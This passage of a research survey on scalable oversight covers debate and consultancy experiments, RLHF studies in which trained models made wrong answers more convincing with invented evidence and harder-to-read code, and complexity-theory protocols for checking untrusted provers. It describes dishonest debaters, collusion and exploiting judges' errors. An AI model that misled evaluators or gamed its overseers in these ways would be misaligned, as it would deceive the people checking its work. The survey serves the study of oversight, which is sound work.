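2. It has no factor between X and its square root.
3. A number with no factor up to its square root is prime.

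Step 3 is true, so step 1 or step 2 must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which. If it could always say which half of a range contained a factor, it could keep halving the range and find the factor after about a thousand answers.

The honest debater can therefore say only that there is a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long honest argument, such as the proof that the quick test works. Barnes and Christiano doubted that the arithmetic version would fool a judge, because the judge could learn that ruling out every factor is much harder than showing that one exists, but their physics arguments had no similar feature to alert a judge.

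Checking a few steps hardly helps. Suppose the judge sees an argument with 100 steps that is equally likely to be sound or to have one false step. If the judge checks k steps at random and finds them all correct, the probability that the argument is sound is:

1 / (1 + (1 − k/100))

After the judge checks 50 steps, this is only 67%. To reach 95%, the judge must check 95 of the 100 steps, so the debate saves almost no work.

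Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in their own debates. This may be because a dispute about a story usually comes down to a few claims that a quotation can support or refute. Their judges could also ask questions, unlike the judges in the physics debates. So the result offers little reassurance about long technical arguments.

They suggest that a judge who can't follow an argument should report low confidence, or rule only for a side that has positively proved its case. This would avoid some confident mistakes but leave the question unanswered. It also requires well-calibrated judges, but their judges were overconfident when they felt most certain. Prover-estimator debate, discussed below with other proof systems, is a theoretical attempt to solve the problem.

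### Length and position

A dishonest debater may also win because its speech is longer or comes first. Khan and colleagues' critique-and-refinement method produced longer speeches that won more often, but they couldn't tell whether the speeches were better or the judge just preferred longer ones. So they tested the judge's preference for length and set the word limits described earlier.

In one trial with human judges, debaters wrote either 80 to 110 words per speech or 300 to 350. Judges were about as accurate in both versions as in the other trials. But both debaters always had the same limits, so the trial doesn't show whether judges would favour a long false speech over a short true one. Shared word limits prevent that mismatch in length, although nobody has measured how many wrong verdicts they avoid.

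An answer's position affected model judges more than human judges, and it affected GPT-3.5-Turbo the most. When the experimenters tried using GPT-4-Base to estimate confidence, it always chose answer A, so a dishonest debater assigned that answer could not have lost.

The usual remedy is to judge every debate twice, swapping the answers the second time. Averaging the two verdicts cancels the bias, as it did for opposite consultancies. But if the judge gives 95% to whichever answer comes first, each answer averages 50%. Swapping then shows that the verdict depends only on the order, but it can't recover the correct answer.

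### A confident falsehood against a restrained truth

*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) tested what happens when only the dishonest side tries to persuade. It used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common misconceptions. One agent explained the correct answer neutrally, under instructions to avoid persuasive techniques. Another defended a false answer forcefully and emotionally, under instructions to admit no doubt. Asked whether sharks can get cancer, for example, the second agent replied "Absolutely not" and credited their unique immune system.

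Neither agent could reply to the other. A judge read the two answers in random order, chose one and rated its own confidence from 1 to 5. The same model played all three roles. The experiment used five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and ten word limits from 30 to 300.

Agarwal and Khanna wanted to give confident mistakes more weight. They multiplied the judge's stated confidence by a second measure, based on the probabilities the model gave to the two verdicts. A rating of 4 out of 5 and a probability of 0.92 give a combined confidence of 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736. They then calculated:

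confidence-weighted override rate = total confidence in wrong verdicts / total confidence in all verdicts

Suppose a judge gets three questions wrong with a confidence of 0.8 and seven right with a confidence of 0.5. The plain error rate is 30%, but the weighted rate is 2.4/5.9, or about 41%. (These numbers are made up.)

The weighted rate was generally lowest with a limit of 90 to 120 words. Above that limit, it rose for Mistral 7B and, more mildly, for the Llama and Granite models, but stayed fairly low for Phi-4. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that very short answers don't contain enough detail to show which is true, while long ones leave more room for rhetoric. Phi-4, one of the two largest models, still reported fairly high confidence when it was wrong.

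The experiment doesn't show how many of these mistakes persuasion caused, because it had no unassisted judge for comparison. A model that had already learned the misconception would have chosen the false answer anyway. The honest agent also argued under a handicap that ordinary debate doesn't impose. Liu and colleagues found with their doctored detective debates that style can sway people too.

Agarwal and Khanna propose letting the neutral agent rebut the false answer, using a different model as the judge, and seeking outside verification of some confident verdicts. They tested none of these. A simpler first test would be to let the honest agent argue as forcefully as its opponent.

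## Training from human feedback as a case of the lone advocate

Developers who train a language model with RLHF already depend on judges who hear from a single advocate. The language model is the advocate, the person who rates its answers is the judge, and the rater's approval is the reward. Because paying people to rate every practice answer would be too expensive, a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether people approve of it, and how the reward model scores it. Developers want correct answers, but they train on the reward model's scores, which inherit the raters' mistakes.

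### Where the comparison breaks down

Nobody assigns a false answer to a model in RLHF. The model chooses its own answers and is usually right more than half the time. It can also earn more approval by becoming right more often, which a consultant can't do. If r is the share of its answers that are correct, and h and d are again how often the judge accepts correct and incorrect ones, then:

approval = r × h + (1 − r) × d

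As a made-up example, suppose the model answers correctly 60% of the time (r), and the rater approves 90% of its correct answers (h) and 50% of its incorrect ones (d). If the model gets ten points more of its answers right, approval rises by 4 points. If the rater instead approves ten points more of its incorrect answers, approval also rises by 4 points. In general, each extra point of correctness raises approval by h − d points, so the gain is large only if the rater can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and it is zero if h and d are equal.

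Raters also often compare two answers, but these usually come from the same model and, unlike the two sides of a debate, needn't disagree. On a question with two possible answers, a model that is right 80% of the time, independently on each attempt, gives one correct and one incorrect answer in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of pairs. In the other 68%, the answers agree, so the rater can only choose on other grounds, such as style. Real models tend to repeat their mistakes, so their answers conflict even less often. When they do conflict, the rater is in something like a double consultancy, since neither answer responds to the other.

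The reward model may contain information that a consultancy judge lacks. For instance, it may have memorized the answers to many practice questions, but that doesn't help with questions whose answers nobody knows.

### Letting the consultant choose

Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argued that researchers should stop comparing debate with a consultant who must defend a false answer half the time. In his version of open consultancy, the model picks an answer and defends it, and its reward is the probability the judge gives to that answer. After training, people ask the model for its choice and accept it without a judge. Roger considered this a stronger baseline and closer to RLHF.

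Roger argues that when a model chooses which answer to defend, training gives it a reason to pick the most convincing one, even if it is working against its overseers. Let T be how convincing its best argument for the true answer is, and F the same for the false answer. If T is greater than F and the model estimates this correctly, it gets more reward by defending the true answer. If T and F are equal, a hostile model can choose the false answer every time without losing reward, whereas a coin toss would make it defend the true one half the time. Roger says that in this case people should toss a coin themselves instead of consulting the model.

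Open consultancy could even beat debate if judges are erratic. Suppose the judge's reaction to each argument varies at random, and true arguments are on average more convincing by a fifth of a standard deviation. In a debate with one argument for each side, the judge would choose the true answer only about 56% of the time. But a consultant trained on a very large number of verdicts can't predict the random part, so it does best by always arguing for the side with the higher average, which is the true one. The calculation assumes that hearing the arguments together doesn't change how convincing each one is, which Roger called somewhat unrealistic.

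A model that is free to choose its answer can also work through the problem before committing to one. A consultant assigned an answer might find that an honest calculation leads to the other one.

In the comments on the post, a researcher who had worked on the consultancy experiments defended the coin toss as a way to compare protocols rather than to get answers. They pointed out that a model trained through debate would also learn to choose the answer most likely to win, so the fair comparison is between open consultancy and open debate. Roger agreed that debate used as a reward would have the benefits he had claimed for open consultancy.

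Another commenter disputed that T is greater than F when the judge hears only one side. A skilled advocate can argue plausibly that √3 is rational or that it is irrational. A judge may accept either argument when hearing it alone, but has to reject one after hearing both.

The experiments with human consultants give this objection only partial support. The student consultants convinced judges far more often when honest than when dishonest, so the truth was more convincing on average. But open consultancy needs T to exceed F on each question, not just on average. On any question where it doesn't, training teaches the model to give the false answer every time.

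Training the judge creates another problem, because a judge who learns that the consultant is nearly always right will approve every answer. Once every answer earns the full reward, the model has nothing left to learn from. Roger therefore wants the judge to score each argument as though a coin toss had decided the consultant's side, even though his proposal no longer assigns sides that way.

Roger gave a 70% probability that open consultancy, with a consultant trained by reinforcement learning, would beat both ordinary consultancy and debate on the QuALITY stories. He gave a 50% probability that a version in which the model reasons before choosing an answer would do the same on very hard science questions.

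### Judges who follow the advocate's choice

Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy by reusing their existing transcripts. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model that played the advocates, to answer each question directly, then kept only the consultancies in which it had argued for that answer. For open debate, they reused the same debates but recorded which debater, called the protagonist, was defending the model's own answer.

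The model chose correctly on 88% of questions with hidden texts, 84% of visible problems and 71% of questions about images. In open consultancy, judges usually accepted the model's choice, almost as often when it was wrong as when it was right.

In open debate, judges rejected far more of the protagonist's wrong answers, but also somewhat more of its right ones. On hidden texts, judges were more accurate overall with open consultancy. On visible problems and images, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, while weaker judges did worse with open debate.

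The questions the model got wrong were presumably harder than the ones it got right, which may be part of why judges missed its errors. Difficulty doesn't explain the difference between the protocols, because the model's choices were the same in both.

Which protocol is more accurate depends on how often the advocate is right. Suppose that in open consultancy the judge accepts 95% of right choices and rejects 15% of wrong ones, and that in open debate the figures are 85% and 55%. (These numbers are made up.) Then:

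- accuracy in open consultancy = 0.95r + 0.15(1 − r)
- accuracy in open debate = 0.85r + 0.55(1 − r)

| Advocate chooses correctly | Always agreeing | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 63% | 73% |
| 80% | 80% | 79% | 79% |
| 90% | 90% | 87% | 82% |

Debate gains 40 points on wrong choices and loses 10 on right ones, so it does better overall only if more than one choice in five is wrong. If the advocate is very reliable, a judge would do better to always agree than to use either protocol.

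But accuracy may be the wrong measure if the verdicts will train a model. Out of 1,000 answers from the advocate who is right 90% of the time, judges approve 85 of the 100 wrong ones under open consultancy and 45 under open debate. They also reject 45 right answers under open consultancy and 135 under open debate. Open debate therefore leads to more mistakes in total, but training on its verdicts would reward about half as many wrong answers.

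That trade-off may be avoidable. An opponent who must attack every answer will attack correct ones, whereas the critics that Elasky and colleagues tested were free to agree.

None of this tests Roger's prediction. The consultant in the study by Kenton and colleagues was not trained to be as convincing as possible, and Roger noted in a comment on the study that it leaves open whether arguing for the truth is the best strategy for a model with that training.

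### Deferring to a model that is usually right

People can appear to supervise a model well when they are mostly trusting it. In a 2022 experiment, Bowman and colleagues had people answer hard questions while chatting with a language model. The pairs did better than either the people or the model alone. Participants said they had cross-examined the model, which suggested that questioning a single assistant could work as oversight.

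In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts. On exam questions from many subjects, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to a correct answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one (p = 0.013). They were most accurate when they sent no messages. A replication with a stronger model found the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer.

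This strategy can beat both partners without anyone evaluating an argument. Suppose a person feels sure of 40% of the questions and gets 95% of those right. The model is right 65% of the time on every kind of question. If the person answers the familiar questions and copies the model on the rest, the pair's accuracy is:

0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 65% = 77%

The model alone gets 65%. The person alone, guessing among four options on the unfamiliar questions, gets 53%. If the model is instead right 97% of the time, the pair gets about 96%, so the person now makes the result slightly worse. (These numbers are made up.) With either model, the person catches none of its errors on the unfamiliar questions, which are the ones that require oversight.

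The message counts support this explanation but don't prove it. People probably send more messages about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern even if their questioning helped. The pattern was also absent on the QuALITY stories, where participants had five minutes with a text too long to read in that time. Recchia and colleagues point out that the strategy would be useless there because people couldn't already know the answers, so the gain on that task needs another explanation.

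They also ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5-Turbo about difficult questions with two possible answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people using it 69% (p = 0.003). People who also saw arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, not significantly different from the model alone.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers had much more time to answer 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Half of them also received research suggestions written by GPT-4.

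Participants were right 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without them. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so participants could have done at least as well by agreeing with it every time and skipping the research.

The research helped somewhat, because people moved less toward GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. But their confidence still rose after researching wrong answers, and many took a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided." Judges in consultancy had the same problem, but in this case nobody was hiding the evidence. It was online, and people who weren't experts in surgery or law didn't know where to look.

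The suggestions may have failed because they weren't very good. Subject experts reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert toward the correct answer. Better suggestions might have helped, so the result is better evidence about GPT-4 as a research guide than about guided research in general.

Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model as the consultant in which an oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy. In the experiments where debate helped people, the consultants had argued for assigned answers.

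### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

The studies of open consultancy used models without training them further. Wen and colleagues instead trained models with RLHF and had people evaluate answers from before and after the training. In one task, the model chose between two possible answers to a QuALITY question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a competitive-programming problem.

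For the stories, the experimenters first trained Llama 2 7B to imitate the arguments that Michael and colleagues had collected. They then trained it with one of two reward models, one based on human verdicts in the experiments by Khan and colleagues and the other on user votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. For the programming problems, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

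Thirty-five freelancers evaluated the answers about stories. They had the full text but only three minutes per question. Ten engineering and computer science students evaluated the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. None of the evaluators knew whether an answer came from before or after the training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Mistaken verdicts | Wrong answers approved |
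|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, earlier human verdicts | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of more answers after the training, but the models were barely more accurate, if at all. The last column, which corresponds to d in the earlier notation, covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. With the first reward model, people ended up doing worse than chance.

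Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the evaluators' extra mistakes. They used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards. Depending on the task and reward, 71% to 90% of evaluators made more mistakes after the training, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

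Before training, the story model's arguments often had obvious flaws, such as starting in favour of one answer and ending in favour of the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. In one case, it made up statistics about the economic benefits of free academic journals, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

The programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated control flow. Evaluators had to rely on their own tests, usually three to five, and wrong programs could now pass them all. One such program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, while the earlier version had passed 58.3% but failed the first test the evaluator wrote.

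### What the retest changed

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the story model rarely received enough of the story to answer the question. During training, the software cut each story from an average of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to 482. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model received none of the story. A model in this position can't learn to answer correctly, so it can gain more approval only by sounding more convincing.

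The critics repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full story available to both models. They also switched to Llama 3.1 8B, which can read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas accuracy in the original experiment went from about 52% to about 50%.

When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. By their definition, then, the model wasn't exploiting the reward model. That definition may be too narrow, because a model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays flat could still be learning to persuade.

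Wen and colleagues replied that they had hidden the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate raters who have no time to check a long text. They compared this to the hidden-text experiments on debate. But the judges in those experiments saw verified quotations, while this reward model could not tell a real quotation from an invented one. The defence also doesn't cover how little of the story the model itself saw. A consultant is supposed to be an expert who has read the text, and this one had usually read less than a tenth of it. About this, they said only that popular training software commonly shortens texts.

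The story results therefore measure how much more convincing a model can become when neither it nor the reward model can find the right answer, not how often ordinary RLHF would have this effect. The programming result is less affected. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the increase. They also accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

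The critics did not repeat the human evaluation. The corrected model still got 28% of its answers wrong, and people may find those more convincing than the wrong answers it gave before training.

Neither experiment settles Roger's prediction about the QuALITY stories. Testing it would require a consultant that has read the whole story and a judge that sees only what the consultant quotes. The original consultant had read too little of the story, and the reward model in the retest could read all of it.

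## One prover or two in complexity theory

Irving and colleagues supported their 2018 proposal with an analogy to complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Since 1985, complexity theorists have studied interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a claim is true. In the analogy, the prover corresponds to the advocate and the verifier to the judge.

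An interactive proof must have two properties:

- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover can get the verifier to accept it, at least with high probability.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept it, except with low probability.

In the notation used for consultancy, completeness keeps h high and soundness keeps d low. If h is 100% and d is at most 5%, accuracy is at least 97.5%. But h and d are averages over the questions and consultants in an experiment. An interactive proof has to meet both conditions on every claim, and soundness has to hold against the best possible liar. An experiment can't establish that kind of soundness, because there might be a better lie than any it tested.

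### Proving that something doesn't exist

A prover can show that some key on a ring opens a door by handing over that key. If the prover claims instead that no key opens it, there is nothing to hand over, and the verifier would have to try them all. An opponent who knows which key works can refute a false claim of this kind by naming the key, and the verifier then has to try only that one. If the opponent would always name a working key, their silence, unlike a lone prover's, is evidence that there isn't one.

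Some claims mix existence and absence. Take three variables, x, y and z, each of which is 0 or 1, and this formula:

(x = 1 or y = 1) and z ≠ y

The claim is that there is a value of x such that, for every value of y, there is a value of z that makes the formula true. Two debaters can settle this by taking turns:

1. The debater defending the claim picks x = 1.
2. The opponent, who wants the formula to be false, picks y = 0.
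3. The defender picks z = 1.
4. The judge substitutes the three values and finds that the formula is true, so the defender wins.

If the opponent had picked y = 1, the defender would have picked z = 0 and still won. If the claim were instead that a single value of z works for both values of y, the defender would have to pick z before the opponent picked y. The opponent would then set y equal to z, making the formula false, and the defender would correctly lose, because the new claim is false.

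Either way, the judge checks one combination of values out of eight. With 100 variables, the judge still checks only one, out of about 10³⁰. If the debaters took turns picking those variables, a lone prover writing out the whole defence would need a reply to each of about 10¹⁵ sequences of the opponent's choices.

The debate gives the right answer only if both sides play well. If the defender starts with x = 0, for example, the opponent can pick y = 0 and win, even though the original claim is true.

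### What a verifier can check

Complexity theorists call a computation efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. They ask which problems an efficient verifier can check with different kinds of help.

NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a reasonably short written proof that the verifier can check in polynomial time. The key on the ring is one such proof. The prover is like a consultant who gives one speech and takes no questions.

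PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes every problem in NP, and most researchers believe, without proof, that it is larger. Deciding whether claims like the one about x, y and z are true, with any number of variables, is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues used this to show that debate with optimal play can solve every problem in PSPACE, even though the judge works in polynomial time.

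A lone prover can also reach PSPACE if the verifier asks random questions, so an opponent is not essential. Shamir published the proof in 1992, building on Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan's method for proving that no counterexample exists.

For example, suppose a prover claims that no values of x and y make the statement "x and y" true. This is false, because the statement is true when x and y are both 1. The verifier replaces "and" with multiplication, which turns the statement into x × y. The sum of x × y over the four combinations of 0 and 1 is the number of combinations that make the statement true. This sum is 1, but the prover claims it is 0. Both parties use arithmetic that wraps around to 0 after 100, so there are 101 possible numbers.

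1. The verifier asks for the total over y alone, as a straight-line function of x. The correct function is x, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, which would expose the lie. So the prover sends a false line, such as one that is 0 everywhere.
2. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false line is wrong for at least 100 of the 101 possible values of x. The verifier picks one at random, say 37.
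3. The correct total at x = 37 is 37, but the prover has committed to 0. When the verifier asks for 37 × y as a function of y, the prover has to send another false line.
4. The verifier picks a random y, say 85, multiplies 37 by 85 and compares the result with the prover's line.

The lie goes undetected only if one of the two random numbers is a point where a false line crosses the correct one. The chance of that is at most 2/101, or about 2%, and a larger range of numbers makes it smaller.

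Random questions work better here than they would in checking a story, because the algebra forces a prover who claims a false total to send functions that are wrong almost everywhere.

But the verifier has to do the arithmetic without mistakes. It also has to evaluate the statement at x = 37 and y = 85, where the logical expression "x and y" no longer has its ordinary meaning.

### When the verifier consults a person

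Many of the questions people want AI systems to answer depend on human judgement, not just calculation. Theorists model a person as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how it reached the answers. A person can say whether a clause in a contract is fair, but nobody knows how to ask that person for a verdict on a numerical input such as x = 37.

A result relativizes if it still holds when everyone can consult the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. Shamir's result does not relativize. Fortnow recounts in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* that he and Sipser had already constructed an oracle for which some claims that no counterexample exists have no interactive proof.

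The reason is the same as in the key ring example. Suppose a black box answers yes or no to every string of 100 bits, and a prover claims that it always answers no. If it answers yes to just one string, a verifier who tries a million strings at random has less than one chance in 10²⁴ of finding it. A dishonest prover won't reveal that string, but an opponent would, and the verifier could then check it with one query. This is why the debate result relativizes.

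Oracle results are easy to overinterpret. After constructing their oracle, Fortnow and Sipser conjectured that some claims of this kind had no interactive proof even without an oracle. Three years later, in 1989, Fortnow helped prove the opposite. He also showed that Shamir's result still holds for oracles that can answer at the in-between points the algebra requires. He warned against drawing conclusions from oracles that answer at random.

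Human judgement isn't random, but it also isn't known to be a polynomial of the kind Shamir's method needs. The oracle results rule out using that method on an arbitrary black box, but they leave open whether some other method could exploit regularities in how people judge. Alignment researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) nevertheless argue that a result on interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety, as Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) report in *How to Avoid Debate*. This requirement is a rule of thumb, and a method that exploited such regularities could be an exception to it.

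### Rivals and accomplices

Complexity theorists had been studying proofs with two provers since 1988, but those provers cooperate. Both want the verifier to accept, and they can agree on a story beforehand but can't communicate once the questions start. The verifier questions them separately and compares their answers, like a detective interviewing two suspects.

Two-prover interactive proofs work because the provers are kept separate, whereas debate depends on the debaters being rivals. Debaters can read everything the other writes, but the protocol fails if they collude. Double consultancy has elements of both, since its consultants work separately and argue for opposite answers. But the judge can't test the consultants by checking whether their accounts match, because they were never supposed to agree.

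Two cooperating provers can reach NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long. That result also fails with some oracles. Competing provers can reach NEXP with any oracle if each can cross-examine copies of the other that don't remember their earlier answers. A debater then has to give consistent answers across many separate cross-examinations.

| Who helps the verifier | Problems it can check | Does the result hold with any oracle? |
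|---|---|---|
| One prover, written proof | NP | Yes |
| One prover, random questions | PSPACE | No |
| Two competing provers | PSPACE | Yes |
| Two cooperating provers, kept apart | NEXP | No |
| Two competing provers with cross-examination | NEXP | Yes |

### What honesty costs the debater

The PSPACE result assumes that debaters can always find the best move. In a game with 100 variables, that may require searching more continuations than a real model can, so an honest debater could lose only because the winning reply is too hard to find.

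*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater can always win using only polynomial time, even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. The honest debater does about as much work as solving the problem directly would take, and the verifier needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the task is.

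One example is a long legal contract drafted by a model. To check it, a person would have to judge every passage, which is too much work to do for each practice answer in training. In a debate, one side can claim that every passage is sound and the other can point to a passage that isn't, so a person reads only that passage.

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two models of equal ability, one of them truthful. For tasks like the contract, the 2023 result largely removes the need for equal ability, because an honest debater who can do the whole task can beat a much stronger liar. But training still has to produce a debater that plays the honest strategy, and the task must break down into steps that the honest debater can carry out and a person can judge.

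In a simple recursive debate, one debater splits a claim into smaller claims and the other picks one to dispute. This can fail when the argument is obfuscated and neither debater can tell which smaller claim is false. If one of 100 smaller claims is false, the honest debater can only guess, and picks the false one 1% of the time.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) removed the need to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, still splits the claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true. The prover then has to show that one of these estimates is too high or too low.

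In the example, the estimator can give each of the 100 smaller claims a 99% probability of being true. It then expects one of them to be false, so it can confidently reject the main claim without saying where the flaw is. To win, the prover would have to pick a smaller claim for which 99% is clearly wrong, but the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either. If the prover could find it efficiently, an estimator of similar ability could have found it too and adjusted its estimates.

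The guarantee is that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent. It requires the honest argument to be stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't overturn its conclusion. Without this requirement, an estimator could assign 99% to each step of a sound 100-step proof and still reject the proof. A true claim whose only known proof is a long chain of necessary steps may therefore fall outside the guarantee.

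The estimator's work also grows with the number of levels in the debate, the number of smaller claims at each level, the required stability and the desired accuracy. UK AISI lists as open problems whether any of this work can be reduced and how to bring back counterarguments, which this protocol leaves out. Prover-estimator debate is therefore quite different from the debates in the experiments.

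### Spot-checking a single prover

Chen and colleagues looked for a way to use human judgement without an opposing prover. Earlier work by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had shown that no single-prover method can do this for every computation. If the result depends on all of the oracle's answers being correct, the verifier has to check them all.

So Chen and colleagues considered computations that are robust, meaning that the result stays the same if a small share of the human answers, called ε, is wrong. Their most efficient protocol for this case works as follows:

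1. The prover carries out the whole computation and records every question for the human and the answer.
2. The prover sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, which makes it practically impossible to change any entry later.
3. Using an established cryptographic method, the prover shows that it knows a record that matches the fingerprint and leads to the claimed result.
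4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, asks a person those questions and compares the answers.

If ε is 1%, the verifier asks 200 questions, whether the record has ten thousand entries or ten million. If more than 1% of the entries are false, the chance that all 200 checks miss them is at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, and repeating the protocol lowers that chance. If no more than 1% are false, the result is correct anyway. The guarantee covers only provers that work in polynomial time, because one with unlimited computing power could forge the fingerprint. A slower version of the protocol doesn't have this limitation.

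Spot checks were nearly useless against the 100-step argument with one false step. They work here only because robustness rules out such arguments.

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption, because people make mistakes and an important result shouldn't depend on a few of their answers. But their opening example, taken from the 2023 work on debate, is a legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. If one passage in 1,000 is ruinous, changing a single answer changes the verdict.

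They suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, such as asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. Simple repetition isn't enough for the contract. If ten people judge each of the 1,000 passages, about five wrong answers out of 10,000 can change the majority on one passage. So ε has to be below 0.05%, and the verifier needs more than 4,000 checks, while reading every passage once would take only 1,000. Having 100 people judge each passage doesn't help, because half the answers on one passage are still 0.05% of the total. With an opponent, the verifier would need to read only the disputed passage.

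Their other protocol needs just one question to the oracle, but the oracle's answers must follow a low-degree polynomial. Any database can be extended to meet this condition, so the protocol might suit claims about a large collection of documents. For human judgement, it has the same difficulty as Shamir's method. Neither protocol helps with tasks that nobody knows how to specify as a computation, and Chen and colleagues have not yet tested their protocols in practice.

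### A verifier who makes mistakes

In the work of Chen and colleagues, the verifier is an algorithm that occasionally consults a person. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, the person is the verifier and may get a check wrong. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and let c be the lowest chance that the person does it correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most:

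1 − c(1 − q)

Each time the claim passes a check, the person multiplies the evidence for it by the inverse of this number. The evidence starts at 1, and the person accepts the claim once it reaches 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable risk of accepting a false claim. If any check fails, the person rejects the claim. The chance of accepting a false claim is then at most δ, however the model adapts its answers.

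For example, suppose a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer lists 100 requirements, such as that one speaker's two sessions don't overlap, and checks them at random. If only one is violated, a check done correctly still misses it 99% of the time, so q is 0.99. With c at 90% and δ at 5%, the organizer needs 332 passed checks, more than three times as many as it takes to go through the list once. And since a mistake in any check could make the organizer reject a correct schedule, the guaranteed chance of accepting one falls to almost zero.

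Random checks are much more useful when each is likely to expose an error. To check a claimed product of two large tables of numbers, a person can multiply both sides by a random list of numbers and compare the results, which catches a wrong product at least half the time. Under the paper's assumptions about human effort, a person who does five such checks accepts a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time, compared with 6.2% for a person who does the whole multiplication once, and accepts a correct product at least 91% of the time. No experiment has measured how reliably people do these checks.

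Without prescribed checks, a dialogue can look like an interactive proof but be neither complete nor sound, as happened in the paper's simulations with models. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 freely and then accepted or rejected its answer. On a set of difficult science questions, it accepted 15% of the wrong initial answers and 67% of the right ones without revision. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder benchmark, it accepted 32% of the wrong ones and 25% of the right ones.

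### Judges who can be exploited

In the game with x, y and z, the judge only had to substitute three values into a formula. Suppose the judge gets seven of the eight combinations right but wrongly thinks the formula is false when x = 1, y = 1 and z = 0. The opponent can then pick y = 1 every time, and the defender always loses even though the claim is true. A judge who is wrong about one combination in eight can therefore be wrong in every debate, because a debater can steer the game toward that combination.

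Doubly-efficient debate and the protocols of Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a correct answer in terms of human judgements. They guarantee that the verifier reaches the same result it would get by asking a person about every step. If longer or more confident passages fool that person, the guarantee applies to the fooled person's verdict. Asking several people helps with random mistakes, but not if the same passage fools them all. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input as a separate requirement, alongside a solution to obfuscated arguments.

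*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a debate that allows for such errors. One debater, Alice, defends a claim, and the other, Bob, may overwrite the human's answers to a small share of questions, again called ε. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if she has an argument that survives any errors on that share of questions.

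It is hard to decide which questions ε should be a share of. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they ordinarily face, but trained debaters could steer every debate into that 1%. Measuring errors on the questions that debaters actually ask would avoid this, but would require finding out how often people are wrong about those unusual questions.

Allowing for errors can also make true claims impossible to defend. Wei Dai pointed out in a comment on the post that the questions relevant to any one topic may be a tiny share of all questions. If Bob can choose which answers to overwrite after hearing the topic, he can overwrite all the relevant ones.

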